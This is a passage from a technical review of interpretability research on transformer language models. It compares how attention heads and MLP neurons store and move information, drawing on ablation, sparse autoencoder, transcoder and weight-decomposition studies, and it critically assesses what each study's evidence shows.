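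The disagreement could also arise because the first test measures whether attention is sufficient to restore the answer, while the second measures whether it is necessary. If Qwen has two routes to the same fact, early attention can be sufficient without being necessary, like one of two redundant heads.

None of these tests shows that Qwen's attention layers store the facts. Many subjects are several tokens long, and the noise corrupts all of them. Restoring an attention output from the normal run at the subject's last token may simply bring back information about the earlier parts of the name, which later MLP layers could then use to look up the fact. With tracing, as with ablation, it is hard to tell a component that moves information about the subject from one that stores the association. Attributing the differences between Qwen and LLaMA to architecture also needs caution, because their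 designs are very similar and differences in training may matter more.

Researchers can test smaller models more directly. Dugan and colleagues used an MLP swap and found the facts in the MLP, while Ravfogel and colleagues used a frozen-MLP test and found them largely in the embeddings. Tracing might highlight the MLP in both cases, because both models need its output to produce the answer.

### Assigning recall and reasoning to different components

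In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) tried to separate memory from computation across a whole model. They report that factual recall and multi-step reasoning use different layers, heads and neurons. The abstract mentions three families of models, but they analyse only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The study used 60 prompts, half for recall and half for reasoning. A typical recall prompt is "What is the capital of France?" In the matching reasoning prompt, the model must work out which continent Paris is in from the statements that Paris is the French capital and that France is in Europe. Other reasoning prompts came from linguistics competitions and required the model to infer the grammar of an unfamiliar language from translated sentences.

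These prompts differ in more than whether they require reasoning. The question about Paris is almost three times as long as the one about France, although the researchers say they balanced length. It also contains its answer, *Europe*, so the model could answer by copying that word or by recalling where Paris is. The linguistics puzzles contain words in rare languages. A head that responds to length, repeated names or foreign words would therefore appear specific to one of the tasks.

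For each head, the researchers compared measures such as how widely it spread its attention on the two sets of prompts. They found a consistent difference in 583 heads, or 74% of the total. They linked 239 of these to recall and 219 to reasoning, and classed the other 125 as "mixed", so only 58% of all heads had a clear link to one task. Such a link shows that a head behaves differently on the two sets of prompts, but not that the model uses the head for only one of them or that the head affects the answer at all.

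The ablations are better evidence. Disabling the components that preferred recall lowered recall accuracy by 15% and reasoning accuracy by 2%. Disabling those that preferred reasoning lowered reasoning accuracy by 14% and recall accuracy by 3%. Random ablations of the same size lowered both by 2%. We would expect this selective damage if recall and reasoning were separate, but if these figures refer to the 30 prompts of each kind, each main effect amounts to only four or five questions. The model also kept most of its accuracy on each task after losing the components supposedly responsible for it, so either other components contribute much of that accuracy or they compensated for the loss. The researchers disabled the two sets separately, so the interaction between them is unknown.

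The division by layer is even weaker. Fartale and colleagues' cross-validated list assigns reasoning to layers 1, 2 and 18, and recall to 15 layers ranging from 3 to 25, although they summarise their results as recall in the early layers and reasoning in the late ones.

Both sets of components included attention heads and MLP neurons. About a third of the neurons had a strong task preference, with those for recall concentrated around layer 4 and those for reasoning around layer 22. So even if recall and reasoning did use different components, each would use some attention heads and some MLP neurons.

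## Sparse features learned from attention and MLP activations

Ablating a head removes everything the head does, so if it serves several functions, the experiment measures their combined effect. The same is true of neurons. Researchers have therefore looked for smaller units by training a second network to break a model's activations into simpler parts. This can separate functions that share a head or a neuron, but it often doesn't show whether attention or an MLP computed them. Most results come from GPT-2 Small and larger models, with a few from models of one or two layers.

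### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes in the activations at one place in a model, such as the output of an attention layer at one token position. It then tries to rebuild them by adding up a few directions from a long list. Let $x$ be the vector of activations. In the notation of *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes

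$$f = \operatorname{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

The vector $f$ has many more entries than $x$, and most of them should be zero. The second half, the decoder, has one direction $d_k$ of length 1 for each entry and adds up the active ones:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_k f_k\, d_k$$

Training adjusts all these weights to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k$$

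The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

Each entry of $f$ is a learned feature, consisting of a direction and a number for how strongly that direction is present. The SAE learns these features without labels. Researchers name each feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most and checking which next tokens its direction makes more likely. The first section defined a feature as a property of the input that the network represents. Learned features are meant to capture such properties but may not match them.

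The technique is a form of dictionary learning. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces it to a paper by Olshausen and Field, who modelled biological neurons as the sparse factors behind natural images. In the triangle example from the first section, three features shared two dimensions, and three dot products recovered them. An SAE has to find the features' three directions from the mixed vectors alone. This is possible if the features usually occur one at a time, because most of the vectors then lie along one of the three directions.

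The experimenter has to choose the number of features, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this is separate from the unknown number the model really uses. The penalty also shrinks the feature strengths. Suppose only one feature is present, with a strength of 3. The loss is then $(3 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 3 - \lambda/2$, so with $\lambda = 1$ the SAE assigns it a strength of 2.5 instead of 3. Some later designs avoid this shrinkage by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features instead of penalising their size.

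Two measures describe how well an SAE works. L0 is the average number of features active at once. Loss recovered measures how well the language model predicts when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. If the model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.5 with the layer's output set to zero and 3.1 with the reconstruction, loss recovered is 80%.

### Features in attention outputs

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a two-layer model, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B. For each layer, they joined the outputs of all the heads into one vector before the output matrix mixed them. In GPT-2 Small, this vector has 768 numbers, 64 from each of 12 heads, and the SAEs had at least 24,576 features. A feature can therefore span several heads, and each head's part of it can still be identified.

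The GPT-2 Small SAEs had 3 to 21 features active at a time, depending on the layer, and recovered 76% to 99% of the loss. The researchers inspected 30 random features per layer and judged about 80% of them interpretable.

They credited features to heads in two ways. One uses only the weights. It cuts a feature's direction into slices, one per head, and divides the length of a head's slice by the total length of all the slices. The other uses the activations on a particular text. Let $w_h$ be the part of the feature's encoder weights that reads head $h$. Leaving out biases, the input to the feature at position $i$ is

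$$\sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; w_h \cdot W^h_V\, x_j$$

Each term is the amount that one head contributes by attending to one position.

Three families of features appeared in all three models. Induction features predict that a particular token will follow because it did so earlier in the text. Local context features mark a short stretch of text, such as a question that begins with *Which*. High-level context features stay active through most of a text about one subject, such as pets.

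In the two-layer model, an induction feature for *board* is active when the model copies *board* from earlier text, but not when it predicts *board* only from a memorised association with *chalk*. After "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", the model confidently predicts *board*, but the feature is inactive. It becomes active if *chalkboard* has already occurred in the text. One induction head accounted for 94% of the variance in the feature's input, nearly all of it from earlier occurrences of *board* when the feature was strongly active.

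The *Which* feature depended on three heads, each accounting for more than 10% of the variance. All three mainly moved information from the word *Which*, but they did not always attend to the same occurrence. It is therefore unclear whether they share one attentional feature or contribute several similar ones.

To estimate how many heads in GPT-2 Small are polysemantic, Kissane and colleagues examined the ten features with the highest weight-based credit for each of its 144 heads. In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. Another 8 heads had only one or two exceptions, and 4 had exactly two groups of features. The researchers concluded that about 90% of the heads perform at least two tasks. They confirmed this for one head by ablating it, which hurt performance on two unrelated tasks, copying digits and completing web addresses, more than ablating any other head in its layer did.

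Kissane and colleagues consider 90% a lower bound, because a head with ten related features might still have other functions. The figure could also be too high. One head had ten features that all tracked the context. The annotator counted it as polysemantic because the contexts were unrelated, but the researchers acknowledge that it could equally be a general context head. As with the two-head lookup among the toy models, a long list of patterns may come from one simple rule. The method also leaves out features that many heads each contribute to slightly, so it does not measure attention superposition.

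Sparse features revealed a difference between two induction heads that had seemed redundant. The features for one head mostly responded when at least two consecutive tokens matched an earlier passage, while one matching token was enough for the other head's features. The researchers confirmed this without the sparse autoencoder by measuring attention on repeated random tokens. The first head's average attention to the token that induction would predict rose from below 0.3 with one matching token to above 0.7 with longer matches. The second head's average attention was already about 0.7 with one matching token.

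### Features that a head only moves

One feature in the tenth attention layer of GPT-2 Small predicts *half* in phrases such as "two and a half". Kissane and colleagues found this surprising because it seems to require detecting a number together with the word *and*, which they would expect an MLP to do. But any of the nine MLPs before this layer could have detected that combination and written the result to the residual stream. An attention head could then have copied the result to the position where the model predicts *half*.

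The formula for a feature's input makes this possible. The vector $x_j$ that a head reads already contains the output of earlier MLPs. If an earlier neuron $u$ wrote $g(a_u)\,w^{\text{out}}_u$ at position $j$, its share of the feature's input through head $h$ is

$$A^h_{ij}\,\left(w_h \cdot W^h_V\, w^{\text{out}}_u\right) g(a_u)$$

The neuron detected the feature, and the head only scales and moves the result. An SAE trained on the head's output would find the feature whether the head computed it or only passed it on.

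Patching the *Which* feature in the two-layer model revealed such a route. In the first layer, the MLP's output mattered much more than the attention output, especially at the word *Which*. In a separate SAE trained on that MLP, a feature for this token stood out. The MLP therefore supplied the information, and the second layer's heads spread it over the rest of the question.

Passing features along may be common. Lerner, Balcells and colleagues found in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* that a considerable share of the features in one layer came through from the layer before. Jermyn and colleagues added attention-output features to diagrams of how MLP features affect each other in a model. This helped less than they expected, because the attention features often resembled the MLP features already in the diagram or were easy to guess from them. We would expect this if heads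 mostly move features that MLPs have computed.

A model without MLPs removes this ambiguity. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* describes SAEs trained on the query and key vectors of a two-layer, attention-only model. In the model's induction head, query features typically represented "this token is X" and key features "this token follows X". Only a first-layer head could have supplied the information about the previous token, so attention must have produced the key features.

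The same experiment shows a weakness of L0, which counts active features whether or not they matter for the prediction. On a text about the Dursleys, the induction head predicted *urs* after *D* with a probability of 0.88 when the model used the reconstructed queries and keys. Removing the feature for "this token follows D" from the keys lowered the probability to 0.008, and keeping only that feature gave a probability of 0.78. About 100 features were active at a time, so nearly all of them were unimportant for this prediction.

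### One attention pattern for each feature

An ordinary SAE on attention outputs represents what information arrived at a position, but it doesn't include a fixed description of how that information got there. Jermyn and colleagues developed multitoken transcoders to learn both together. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing the activations it is given.

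A multitoken transcoder works in three steps. First, an encoder reads each position $j$ separately and computes the strength of each feature $k$, which we can write as $s_k(x_j)$. Next, each feature mixes the attention patterns of the original heads into a pattern of its own. The weights $\ell_{k,h}$ in this mixture form the feature's head loading vector. The mixture can also include an identity pattern, which leaves the feature at its current position. Finally, a decoder writes the feature's direction $d_k$ wherever the pattern has moved it. Without biases, the predicted output at position $i$ is

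$$\sum_k d_k \sum_{j \le i} \left(\ell_{k,0}\,[i=j] + \sum_h \ell_{k,h}\,A^h_{ij}\right) s_k(x_j)$$

The identity pattern $[i=j]$ is 1 at the current position and 0 elsewhere. A feature works like an MLP neuron if it uses only this pattern, and more like an attention component if it uses only the heads' patterns.

The researchers trained multitoken transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads and often had nearly identical head loading vectors. Other features attended to the current token and negatively to the previous one, using a mixture of heads because a single head cannot attend negatively.

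Jermyn and colleagues tested for attention superposition by training a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error. Its features also looked worse, and more of them connected seemingly unrelated tokens. They took these results as moderate evidence that attentional features are spread over several heads.

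If a transcoder limited to one head per feature needs extra features, that is stronger evidence for sharing between heads than for superposition. In the toy models, heads also shared work because one cancelled another's output or because a computation needed negative weights. The transcoder would need extra features in those cases too, even if the model had plenty of heads.

Features that attended only to the current token were common when the transcoder predicted the residual stream after a whole layer, including the MLP, but much rarer when it predicted the attention output alone. This comparison, mentioned in the first section, is the most direct evidence about the division between attention and MLP.

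The current-token features in the attention output are more informative because no MLP lies between the input and the target. They suggest that heads do some local computation, such as when a head attends from the token *in* to itself and acts as a lookup table. This computation is local only within one layer, since the vector at the current token may already contain information that heads in earlier layers moved there.

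The comparison is less informative about how much local computation the MLP does. The residual stream after a layer contains both the MLP's output and everything that was in the stream before the layer. A transcoder that predicts the whole stream must also reproduce that older content, and the identity pattern is the natural way to do it. Some of the additional features may therefore copy the input rather than imitate the MLP. The researchers give no counts for either group and describe all these results as preliminary.

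Jermyn and colleagues also trained SAEs on value vectors, which hold the information a head will move. They trained one SAE on the heads of layers 4 and 10 together, and a separate SAE on each layer. The joint SAE needed about half as many active features for the same error, which the researchers regard as significant evidence that attention uses representations spanning several layers. Another reason could be that both layers read from the same residual stream. If a feature stays in the stream from layer 4 to layer 10, a joint SAE can represent it once while separate SAEs must represent it twice, even if the heads do unrelated things with it. Work on queries and keys is consistent with this explanation. In a discussion of *Decomposing the QK Circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary*, its researchers suggest that much of the variation inside heads comes from the residual stream and has no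 effect on attention.

Multitoken transcoders reuse the original heads' attention patterns, so they cannot explain why a head attends where it does. A method published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread addresses this by splitting the attention score between two positions into contributions from pairs of features, one from each position. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* reports a test that needs no trained dictionary. In the Pythia-160M heads examined, one to four singular vectors usually accounted for most of a head's preference for one token over others. Before training, that preference was spread over many more vectors. The change with training was weaker in some other heads.

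### Thousands of narrow heads

In 2025, He and colleagues took a different approach, called low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa). They replaced an attention layer with thousands of very narrow heads and trained these to reproduce the layer's output. Each Lorsa head has an OV circuit of rank one, so it reads one direction at earlier positions and writes one direction at the current position. Only the most active heads contribute at each position.

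In Pythia-160M, which has 12 heads per layer, each replacement layer had about 6,000 Lorsa heads, with 64 active at a time. Unlike a multitoken transcoder, Lorsa learns its own query and key weights. To save parameters, every group of 64 Lorsa heads shares one QK circuit, so a layer has 96 different attention patterns. When He and colleagues made the QK circuits narrower than the original model's, the reconstruction became much worse.

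Lorsa found narrower versions of familiar attention heads. One predicted *you* by induction and drew almost equally on two of the model's induction heads. Others predicted the abbreviation of a preceding phrase, continued number sequences or suppressed a repeated subject. In an automated test, GPT-4o described each Lorsa head and then predicted its behaviour from the description. In 24 comparisons with SAE features, Lorsa heads scored higher in 6 and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

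He and colleagues also calculated how many original heads were needed to account for 90% of each Lorsa head. About half of the Lorsa heads needed only one, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. They write in the main text that about 25% are spread across multiple heads, which matches this calculation only if "multiple" means three or more. Either way, many Lorsa heads come mostly from one original head, so original heads can be polysemantic while their functions remain fairly localised.

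On the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads in the larger Llama-3.1-8B move information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. But a rank-one OV circuit can read only what is already in the residual stream, so the embedding or earlier layers may have computed most of these categories. Path patching showed that the heads matter for arithmetic, but it did not show where the categories came from.

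Most of Lorsa's heads never became active, despite a search for better training settings. Because 64 heads share each QK circuit, it is unclear whether they are separate units. Lorsa's errors also tend to occur on the same tokens as those of an SAE trained on the same layer, and in similar directions, so both methods may miss the same part of what attention does.

### Neurons as sparse as learned features

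Researchers use learned features because they believe individual neurons are too polysemantic to be useful units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing neurons with SAE features on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The parents" with *are* rather than *is*.

For each kind of unit, the researchers selected the units that mattered most to the difference between the two verbs' scores. They set the others to their average activations and measured how much of the difference remained. Suppose the difference is 5 in the intact model, 1 with every neuron at its average, and 4.8 with only the selected neurons working normally. The faithfulness of the circuit formed by the selected neurons is then $(4.8 - 1)/(5 - 1) = 0.95$.

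About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and the circuits were about as sparse as those made of SAE features. Arora and colleagues got this result by changing two things from earlier work. First, they measured each neuron's activation instead of the coordinates of the MLP's output, which earlier comparisons had used and which mix the contributions of all the neurons. This change made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. Second, they estimated each neuron's importance with RelP, which freezes the attention weights and other nonlinear parts, so that they could trace effects on the output through a linear model.

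These circuits leave out attention's contribution. The experimenter keeps all the heads running and sets each unselected neuron to its average activation, and the faithfulness score subtracts the model's performance with every neuron at its average. The result shows that the MLPs' part of the task is concentrated in a few neurons, but not how large that part is compared with the heads' part.

The researchers then studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Answering this one requires going from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Their method found 257 important neurons for this question. They picked out 23 whose descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups: *capital*, *state*, *Dallas*, *Texas*, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the *Texas* group made the model name the capital of a different state. Across 50 such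 questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

This is good evidence that the neurons take part in recognisable steps, but weaker evidence that they store the facts. Suppressing a neuron that carries "Texas" would change the answer even if the neuron had received that information from an embedding or a head. Changing the *state* group did not alter the model's top answer, and the other 234 neurons were not in any of the six groups. Since RelP holds attention fixed, the circuit also leaves out what caused the heads to bring information about Dallas to the end of the question.

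Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many features learned by transcoders closely match individual MLP neurons. They examined 13 transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and counted a feature as a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both closely matched those of one neuron. In the late layers of most of these models, neuron features accounted for about half or more of all feature activations. They were much rarer in early layers.

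A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of a transcoder feature. Weaker activations were more mixed, which helps explain why neurons can look polysemantic in one study and clear in another. Transcoders did better on some concepts. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, three polysemantic neurons responded when the model translated the Russian word for "red", while transcoder features that combined two to four neurons represented red cleanly.

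The advantage was greatest for bigrams, which are simple examples of memorised associations. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the unit that best detected each of 1,500 two-token phrases. The best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself in about 76% of cases, while the figure for neurons was close to zero. We would expect this if many neurons each store a little of many associations, as in the construction by Nichani and colleagues. However, Shabalin and Piotrowski are not certain that the model represents these phrases as separate features.

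### A neuron that needs the residual stream

Even a complete description of a model's neurons can fail to explain its predictions. In January 2024, Anthropic researchers described a neuron in a one-layer model that they had trained to activate as few neurons as possible. The neuron responded to *'s* in "it's", to the slash in "and/", and to *of* in "many of" or "some of". No other neuron's activation distinguished the three cases, yet the model made sensible predictions for each.

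A neuron with one fixed output could help with three different predictions because the residual stream also contains the current token. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the neuron adds 3 points each to *been*, *or* and *them*. After "it's", the direct path from *'s* adds 2 points to *been* and subtracts 2 from each of the other two. The totals are 5, 1 and 1, so *been* scores highest. After "and/", the direct path from the slash can raise *or* above the other two in the same way.

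The researchers called this joint superposition between the MLP neurons and the residual stream. An SAE trained only on the MLP's activations cannot resolve it, because the activations in the three cases differ at most in strength. The neuron's weights alone show the three possible meanings but not the current one, which depends on what else is in the stream.

The researchers next replaced the residual stream with the MLP's output, so that the neurons had to carry all the information. Polysemanticity remained. One neuron was weakly active on personal pronouns and strongly active on the *m* of "diplomacy". The output layer can read such a code even though it is linear before the softmax. Suppose that three possible next tokens have the scores $a$, $3a - 3$ and $5a - 8$, where $a$ is the neuron's activation:

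| Activation | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

A different token has the highest score in each row, so one neuron can represent three alternatives through its activation strength alone. An SAE could easily treat these three strengths along one direction as a single feature. Both models had been under unusual pressure to use few neurons, and the second performed much worse than a normal model, so they show that these codes are possible but not that they are common.

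### How much depends on the method

The number of learned features depends on the width of the dictionary. In a wider dictionary, one general feature may split into several specific ones. In their two-layer model, for example, Kissane and colleagues found 586 features that belonged mainly to one induction head, and 450 of them passed a test for induction on a particular token. The head may follow a single rule, which is to copy whatever followed the current token last time, and the SAE splits that rule by token. Counting these features separately would therefore greatly exaggerate the case for attention superposition.

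The sparsity penalty can also favour features that the model does not use as units. Suppose two perpendicular features often occur together, each with a strength of 1. Representing them separately adds $2\lambda$ to the loss, whereas a single feature pointing halfway between them would have a strength of $\sqrt{2}$ and add only about $1.41\lambda$. If the dictionary has room, the penalty therefore favours adding the combined feature, even if later layers read the two parts separately.

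Different training runs can produce different dictionaries, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating an SAE's features as the unique set of features in a model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting values. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 of them had a close match in the second run, and about half of those were neuron features. In narrower dictionaries, neuron features made up most of the matches. In one of the two training set-ups, many of the other features stayed close to their random starting directions.

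They also compared how small changes in the MLP's input affect the MLP's output and the transcoder's output. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored about the same, and all the other features together scored about 0.05. Most of the transcoder's local agreement with the MLP therefore came from features that copy neurons. This measure covers only small changes, so the other features might still be useful for describing larger ones.

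Lower reconstruction error does not guarantee a better explanation, although reconstruction error is a more familiar objection to sparse features. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in an MLP layer and added a trained linear correction to their output. This reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than a transcoder did but preserved the model's predictions better. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an SAE that reconstructed activations more accurately than its predecessor, but human judges found its features about equally interpretable.

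Researchers usually have no list of the true features to compare a dictionary against. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) propose comparing SAEs, on specific tasks, with features constructed from known concepts. This gives a clearer standard, but only for tasks whose relevant concepts are already known.

Another safeguard is to use SAE features to form a hypothesis, then test it without the SAE. Kissane and colleagues did this with the sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary. Earlier researchers knew that some heads in GPT-2 Small pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but not what the signal encoded. From three SAE features, Kissane and colleagues hypothesised that it encoded whether the name had come before or after *and*. They replaced the relevant attention outputs with ones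 from prompts that had different names and extra text but the same order around *and*. This preserved 93% of the model's preference for the correct name, relative to setting those outputs to zero. Using outputs from prompts that differed only in having *alongside* in place of *and* preserved just 43%.

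## Splitting the weights of a small language model into parts

Researchers can split a language model's own weights into parts, whereas sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe its activations with newly learned units that are not part of the model. Attention heads and MLP layers both consist of weight matrices, so one method can handle both, and researchers can remove a part of a matrix to see what changes. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits all the attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer language model.

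### Parts that can go in any combination

Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, the simplest kind there is:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad W x \approx \sum_c u_c\,(v_c \cdot x)$$

Each part measures how far its input $x$ points along one direction, $v_c$, and outputs that amount along another direction, $u_c$. An MLP neuron does the same with a nonlinear function in between. The matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which allows for features in superposition. A remainder matrix makes up any difference between the sum of the parts and the original weights, and training keeps this remainder small.

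A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind, so the method needs a way to choose a good one. It assumes that a model uses only a few of its mechanisms on any token. A separate network estimates the causal importance $g_c$ of each part at each token position, from 0, where removing the part should not change the model's predictions, to 1, where the part has to stay. Training penalises importance so that as few parts as possible have to stay.

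The unimportant parts must also be removable in any combination, wholly or partially. At each position, the experimenter can replace the matrix with

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

and the predictions should stay the same for every permitted choice of the strengths $m_c$.

This is much stricter than removing all the unimportant parts at once. Suppose one part adds 5 points to a token's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant under the weaker test. Removing only one changes the score by 5, so both are important under the stricter rule. The lookup head and the cancelling head in Anthropic's toy model are such a pair whenever the token [0] is absent.

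The rule also excludes decompositions that are just lookup tables of the model's outputs. Such a decomposition would have one part for each text in the training data, which would give the right output for that text and count as unimportant for every other. Keeping only the important part would then reproduce the model's output perfectly on each of these texts. The rule excludes this because switching the other parts back on, even partially, would make the output wrong.

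Trying every combination of strengths is infeasible, so training uses a sample. Some strengths are random, and a search adjusts the others to make the predictions as wrong as possible, which is why the method is called adversarial.

A further penalty discourages parts that do several unrelated jobs. Each part's penalty is proportional to $n \log_2(1+n)$, where $n is the number of times the part is important in a batch of text. This expression is 25.4 for one part that is important 8 times, but totals 18.6 for two parts that are important 4 times each. Splitting a part with two jobs therefore lowers the penalty.

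### How much of the model the parts reproduce

The model has about 67 million parameters and was trained on a subset of the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. Each of its four layers has six attention heads of width 128 and 3,072 MLP neurons, and the residual stream has width 768. The researchers decomposed the query, key, value and output matrices of each layer and the two matrices of each MLP, 24 in total. They left out the embedding matrix, which also serves as the unembedding and holds more than half of the parameters, so the decomposition does not cover any associations stored there.

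Of the 38,912 parts, 9,972 were live, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. About 205 parts, or 2.1% of the live ones, were important at a typical position. A good share of the live parts belonged to attention. In layer 1 (the second layer), 386 of the 848 live parts belonged to attention and 462 to the MLP.

The quality of the reconstruction depends on what happens to the unimportant parts:

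| Parts in use | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 |
| Important parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 |
| Important parts only | 2.94 |

The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The loss is lower when the other parts are set to random strengths than when they are removed, so the "unimportant" parts still help a little.

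The adversarial search is far more damaging. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the KL divergence from the original predictions, which is 0 when the predictions match. For comparison, assigning the same probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would give a divergence of at most 10.8.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
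| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 160 steps, the search has found combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal makes the model much worse than blind guessing.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not survive every adversarial search over the strengths of its parts. Suppose that 1,000 circuits are idle on some text, and each adds interference of 0.01 to a score, half of them upwards and half downwards. The total is close to 0. An adversary who removes only the downward half leaves 500 contributions of 0.01, which raise the score by 5 points. It would be odd to conclude from this that all 1,000 circuits were in use. The evaluation therefore uses the same strengths for a whole batch of 128 texts, so that the search cannot exploit the noise in a single text, but the decomposition still collapses. The researchers think that much greater robustness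 is possible, but they do not know how much is enough for explanations of single predictions to add up to an explanation of the whole model.

The network that estimates importance is another reason for caution. Its published dimensions imply more than 500 million weights, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain, and it reads the whole text, including later tokens. A network that large could compute the answer itself and select parts that produce it. The removal rule limits this risk because the network can force a part to stay on but can't force one to stay off.

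The decomposition largely avoids the feature splitting that affects wide dictionaries. When the researchers varied the number of available parts over an eightfold range, the number in use (by a slightly different definition of "live") stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. The parts also reproduced the MLP layers with less loss than transcoders did with the same number of active units, but this advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective.

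### Previous-token attention without an owner

The six heads of a layer have separate query weights, but the model stores them stacked in one matrix. A query part therefore has one reading direction for the whole layer and a slice of its writing direction for each head. Key parts work the same way. Apart from a scaling factor, the attention score of head $h$ from position $i$ back to position $j$ is a sum over pairs of query parts $c$ and key parts $c'$:

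$$\sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot x_i)\;\left(u^h_c \cdot R_{i-j}\, u^h_{c'}\right)\;(v_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

Here $R_{i-j}$ is a rotation that encodes the distance between the two positions. The outer factors measure how strongly the two tokens activate the two parts. The middle factor depends only on the weights, the head and the distance, so it shows the distances at which each pair of parts contributes most to attention in each head.

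Layer 1 has 15 live query parts and 48 live key parts, and each spans more than one head. On its own, this is weak evidence that the heads work together, because when several heads read the same direction at the same positions, the method penalises one shared part less than a separate part for each head. Removing parts gives better evidence.

Several heads in layer 1 contribute to previous-token behaviour, although head 1 looks solely responsible because it puts around 60% of its attention on the previous token. The layer's largest query part and largest key part, which are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens respectively, interact most strongly at short distances in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed this query part, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query part made no visible difference to average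 attention.

These heads seem to carry different information from the same recent tokens, rather than being redundant copies of each other. The researchers compared the parts of the residual stream that the heads' OV circuits read from and found about as much overlap as random matrices would give, or slightly less. A head of width 128 can read only 128 of the stream's 768 dimensions, which would explain why one head is not enough. The researchers describe this evidence as weak.

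Head 1 also attends to earlier boundaries in the text. This happens when the same query part interacts with a key part that is important on punctuation, brackets and newlines. Head 4 attends to boundaries many tokens back, while other heads attend mostly to recent ones. So one behaviour spans most of the heads, which mostly take part in other behaviours too. As in the toy models, this sharing does not by itself show attention superposition.

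Other behaviours are more local. One query part responds to verbs such as *is* and *seems* and interacts with two key parts, one for *it* and one for words such as *there*. Together they detect phrases like "it is" and "there seems", almost entirely in heads 3 and 5. The query part is also strongly active on *was* in "she was", but it is usually unimportant there because no matching key part is active. Attention therefore detects the conjunction of an earlier token and the current one. The detector is crude and often links a verb to an unrelated *it* in an earlier sentence.

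### Singular vectors of a single head

There is a cheaper way to split a head's weights into rank-one parts. Singular value decomposition writes the QK circuit as

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the head's singular vectors and the singular value $\sigma_k$ gives the strength of each part. It takes no training, but there is no obvious reason why these directions should mean anything to the model. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* examines when they do.

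The study extends the model in *Toy Models of Superposition* by adding an attention head. In the simplest version, 20 features share 10 dimensions, and the head has to attend when one particular feature is in the current token and another is in the earlier token. After training, the QK circuit had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors matched the two features. These features also became perpendicular to all the others, which shared the remaining eight dimensions. In a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions, all 20 pairs that the head had to match lined up with singular vectors.

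The researchers also proved parts of this. If the features are fixed and spread evenly in all directions, and the head uses only one pair, training exactly aligns the strongest singular vectors with that pair. If the spread is uneven but the features overlap little, the alignment is approximate. If the head is fixed instead, a penalty on interference pushes the features to become perpendicular.

Alignment would explain why a few singular vectors usually account for a head's preference in Pythia-160M. If a head attends because of one or two features, only a few terms of the decomposed attention score should be large. Most of the heads examined in GPT-2 showed the same pattern. In Pythia, the pattern disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors without changing the singular values, so it depends on the vectors' particular directions. The largest terms often came from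 the smallest singular values, so a head doesn't necessarily use the strongest part of its weights.

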